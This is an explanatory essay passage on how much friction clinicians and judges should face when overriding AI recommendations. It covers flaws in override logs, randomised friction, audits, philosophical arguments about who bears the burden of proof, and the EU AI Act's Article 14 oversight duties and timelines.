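A doctor's own record usually contains too few disagreements to set an override requirement, though it seems the most direct basis because some people are much better than others at knowing when to override. A doctor with 250 cases a year would have about 65 disagreements, so it would take three years to reach 194. Even with tens of thousands of bail cases, researchers couldn't reliably identify the individual judges in the skilled minority. Chronic care is an exception. Singh and colleagues describe clinicians with 200 patients each who respond to hundreds of recommendations a week, with results appearing in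 patients' blood pressure or hospital admissions within 30 to 90 days. They also treat skill as varying between areas of medicine and over time, so one score per doctor would be misleading.

A personal score is unfair to doctors who take hard cases. Using the success rates from the example, a doctor whose 100 disputes include 90 familiar cases would be right in about 24 disputes, while an equally good doctor with 90 unfamiliar cases would be right in about 76. Kempt and colleagues add that comparing the AI with each doctor's success score would discourage doctors from proposing rare diseases, because those diagnoses are riskier. This could harm the patients who most need a doctor to disagree with the software.

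People also behave differently when their decisions are being evaluated. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who knows how accurate the AI is and how sure she is of her own answer. To be right as often as possible, she should follow an AI that is 80% accurate whenever she is less than 80% sure. If her employer rewards reliance on the AI, and she values the reward as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy, she follows it until she is 90% sure. She then gives up answers she is 85% sure of, even though they are more likely to be right than the AI's. If the employer penalises reliance by the same amount, she keeps answers she is only 75% sure of. A record that counted overrides against doctors would have the same effect as the reward.

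The type of case is therefore the safest basis for deciding how difficult it should be to override the AI. Within each type, the hospital could adjust that difficulty according to the AI's confidence, once it has checked that the confidence scores are well calibrated for cases where the clinician and the AI disagree. Clinicians' personal accuracy records are probably more useful for training, where a misleading score does less damage.

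### How the rule can corrupt its own measure

Hospitals already log overrides, but judging a sample of the log cannot replace the recorded first answers, as the table shows. Each column has 500 disputes, and the AI is right in 300 of them.

| Per 500 disputes | Easy overrides | Friction that mostly deters bad overrides | Friction that mostly deters good overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 150 | 110 | 50 |
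| Wrong overrides | 200 | 90 | 150 |
| Wrong final decisions | 250 | 180 | 300 |
| AI's success rate in logged overrides | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| AI's success rate in all disputes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle column, friction cuts wrong decisions from 250 to 180. But the remaining overrides are better than before, so the AI is right in only 45% of them, and a rule based on the log would remove the friction. In the last column, friction does harm, yet the AI is right in 75% of the logged overrides, so the same rule would make overriding even harder. The success rate in all disputes stays at 60% throughout, which is why the hospital needs the first answers.

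Doctors can also make the first answers unreliable. A doctor who expects a disagreement with the software may enter the answer she thinks it will give instead of her own. If disagreements become rarer but neither the doctors nor the AI has become more accurate, this may be the reason.

Randomising friction helps with a different gap in the records. The 60% is an average for all disputes, but the effect of friction depends on whether the overrides it deters would mostly have been wrong. If the software randomly made overriding easy or hard in each dispute, the first two columns of the table could be the two groups. Comparing them would show that friction deterred 150 overrides, 40 right and 110 wrong, even though the log doesn't identify any of them individually. The software should assign each dispute after the doctor records her first answer, so that she can't adjust her answer to the assignment.

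The drawback is that detecting a drop in wrong decisions from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 disputes in each group. Randomising is also ethical only if both levels of friction are acceptable, so no patient should depend on a phone call that a busy doctor may forget.

The hospital should also audit some cases in which nobody disagreed. Pozzi and colleagues discuss what other researchers call "false confirmation", in which doctor and AI agree on a wrong answer and the doctor becomes surer of it. Agreement gave people similar false reassurance in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, doctor and AI were both wrong on 40 of the 900 they agreed on. A random audit of 100 of those 900 would almost certainly find at least one such error, and typically four or five. The audit should include cases where the doctor changed her answer to match the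 AI's, because if that answer was wrong, the mistake won't show up as a disagreement in the final decision.

### Arguments for a fixed burden on the AI

All of this assumes that the burden of proof should follow accuracy. Some philosophers think it should stay on the AI however good its record is. One argument starts from accountability:

1. Somebody must answer for a decision that can seriously harm a person.
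2. Software can't, so a doctor or judge must.
3. People can fairly answer only for decisions that they can give reasons for.
4. A doctor who accepts the AI's answer against her own judgement can't give reasons for it.
5. So the AI's answer should not replace hers until somebody supplies those reasons.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, defend much of this. They imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees, then dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

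The best reply is that a good record is a reason to believe the AI. If the colleague had been right in 83% of such disputes, ignoring the diagnosis would seem reckless. Kempt and Nagel consider a version of this reply that compares AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe medicines without always knowing how they work, and institutions share responsibility for the side effects. Kempt and Nagel answer that accuracy is a practical reason to believe the AI, but following it decides the dispute in one side's favour without resolving it. A patient who wants the right treatment may not care about that difference. The argument does show that a hospital that pressures doctors to defer should share the blame when the AI is wrong.

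A related argument is that patients and defendants are owed reasons about their own case, so an AI's record on other people's cases can't justify a decision to them. But doctors' reasons also rest partly on other people's cases, such as those in clinical trials. A misdiagnosed patient also has grounds for complaint, even if the doctor gave sincere reasons. The argument is stronger in court, because a score is much harder for a defendant to dispute than an alleged threat to a witness.

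The last argument is that overriding should stay easy even where the AI's record is excellent, because tests reveal only the failures that occur in the tested cases. A single fault can affect thousands of decisions at once, and people who override freely might notice it. But people often miss the pattern in the errors, as hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have done, and audits and an emergency exit can provide much of the same protection. An organisation that has neither still has a strong reason not to discourage overrides, because discouraging them would remove one of its few signs of error.

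### Arguments for a burden on the human

The opposite argument is mostly about results:

1. In some types of case, the AI is right more often than the doctor when they disagree.
2. The doctor can't reliably tell which disagreements are the exceptions.
3. So most overrides in those cases make the decision less accurate.
4. Patients are entitled to the more accurate decision.
5. So a doctor who wants to override should have to supply something extra.

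Pozzi and colleagues don't accept this conclusion as a general rule, but they give an example of the danger it is meant to prevent. In 2015, a human overruled a computerised safety system at the Alton Towers theme park in England, and a rollercoaster then crashed, seriously injuring five people. They add that researchers have hardly studied similar harm in medicine. They also discuss Grote and Berens, who think deferring to a diagnostic algorithm seems reasonable because it has probably learned from several experts' opinions.

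Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that doctors learn things from talking to patients that the software can't process. Measuring accuracy in disputes for each type of case answers the first objection. The second is partly right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may see signs of remorse or a gang tattoo that the tool has no record of, but that demeanour and tiredness can also mislead them. Extra information can therefore make a person's judgement better or worse, and the only way to tell which is to check who was right when the person and the AI disagreed.

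The claim that patients are simply entitled to accuracy is harder to defend. TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, from the University of Oxford's humanities research centre, argues that accuracy is only one relevant consideration, because medical decisions also involve values. In Pozzi and colleagues' example of the small lung clot, both choices are cautious, since the full dose guards against a dangerous clot and the doctor's watchful waiting guards against dangerous bleeding. The patient has also had bad experiences with the drug. The argument is a good objection to a hard stop but a weaker one to requiring a reason, since a doctor can type "patient fears bleeding" in seconds.

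### Arguments for a third party

The case for a second human doesn't depend on who is usually right:

1. Nobody should be the judge in their own case.
2. If the doctor's answer stands by default, she is judging her own diagnosis. If the AI's stands, its output settles a dispute about itself.
3. Another doctor has no stake in either answer and can discuss the case with the first.
4. So another doctor should settle the disagreement.

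Kempt and Nagel base their version of this, the "rule of disagreement", on philosophical work about disagreement between peers. On one common view, if two equally qualified people study the same evidence and disagree, each should become less confident, and they can then discuss their reasons. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI isn't a peer in this sense, because it neither gives reasons nor responds to them. In their view, tools that explain an AI's output don't change this, because the physician has to supply the interpretation.

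Kempt and Nagel also discuss an objection by Braun and colleagues, who see the AI's output as one more piece of evidence for the physician to weigh. On this view, a contrary output puts no special burden on her, just as a surprising blood test wouldn't. Kempt and Nagel reply that a second opinion is supposed to be a complete assessment of equal standing, so AI output that replaces one can't be treated as a mere test result. But a hospital can choose how to present the output. If it shows a probability next to the blood tests, the physician may feel less need to justify disagreeing than if the hospital labels it a "diagnosis".

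Jongsma and Sand think that agreeing with the AI needs justifying too, so they argue that the rule should require a second physician whether or not the first agrees with the AI. The AI would then make diagnosis slower. Reviewing every disagreement but auditing only a random 5% of agreements would reduce the work. At the disagreement rate in Berger and colleagues' data, this would take about 364 second opinions per 1,000 cases, instead of 1,000.

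Delay is a more serious problem. Treatment for a lung clot may have to start quickly, and Pozzi and colleagues point out that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's speed and makes no sense where doctors are scarce, because the need for care there outweighs the worry about responsibility. The tie-breaker results also suggest that a second human helps mainly when the AI is usually right in the disputes. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy on disagreements even if it prefers this rule.

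### What the law requires

EU law has the most detailed rules on this, although the relevant duties don't apply yet. Under the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it "in any particular situation", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026. They must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But the article requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and says oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

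A required click or written reason seems compatible with this wording, because the overseer can still override in every case. A complete ban on overrides seems incompatible with it, even for a type of case where the AI is nearly always right. A rule that requires a colleague's permission is harder to classify. If the hospital names the doctor as the overseer but a pharmacist can refuse her override, she can't decide for herself. If the hospital makes both responsible for oversight jointly, the rule may be acceptable. Strong friction is also hard to reconcile with the concern about over-reliance, because it is meant to make people accept more of the AI's answers. A hospital with evidence from judged disputes could argue that its friction is proportionate, and letting staff bypass it in an emergency would make that argument easier.

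The article puts an explicit burden on the AI's answer for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable this summer. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation explains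 that technical standards and national supervision weren't ready in time.

Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, so an update could bring a hospital's older software under Article 14 just as it makes the accuracy estimates out of date. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could clarify how much friction is proportionate. Courts are unlikely to settle that question until the duties apply.

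Guidance elsewhere is similar but less specific. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, which says that, with few exceptions, a human should be able to intervene in or override an AI's output in medical decisions. The World Health Organization also says that clinicians should be able to override AI decisions. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidance protects the power to overrule without explaining when to use it. There is also little in it about how difficult an override is allowed to be, so a hospital that requires a written reason and one that requires a phone call could both claim to follow it.
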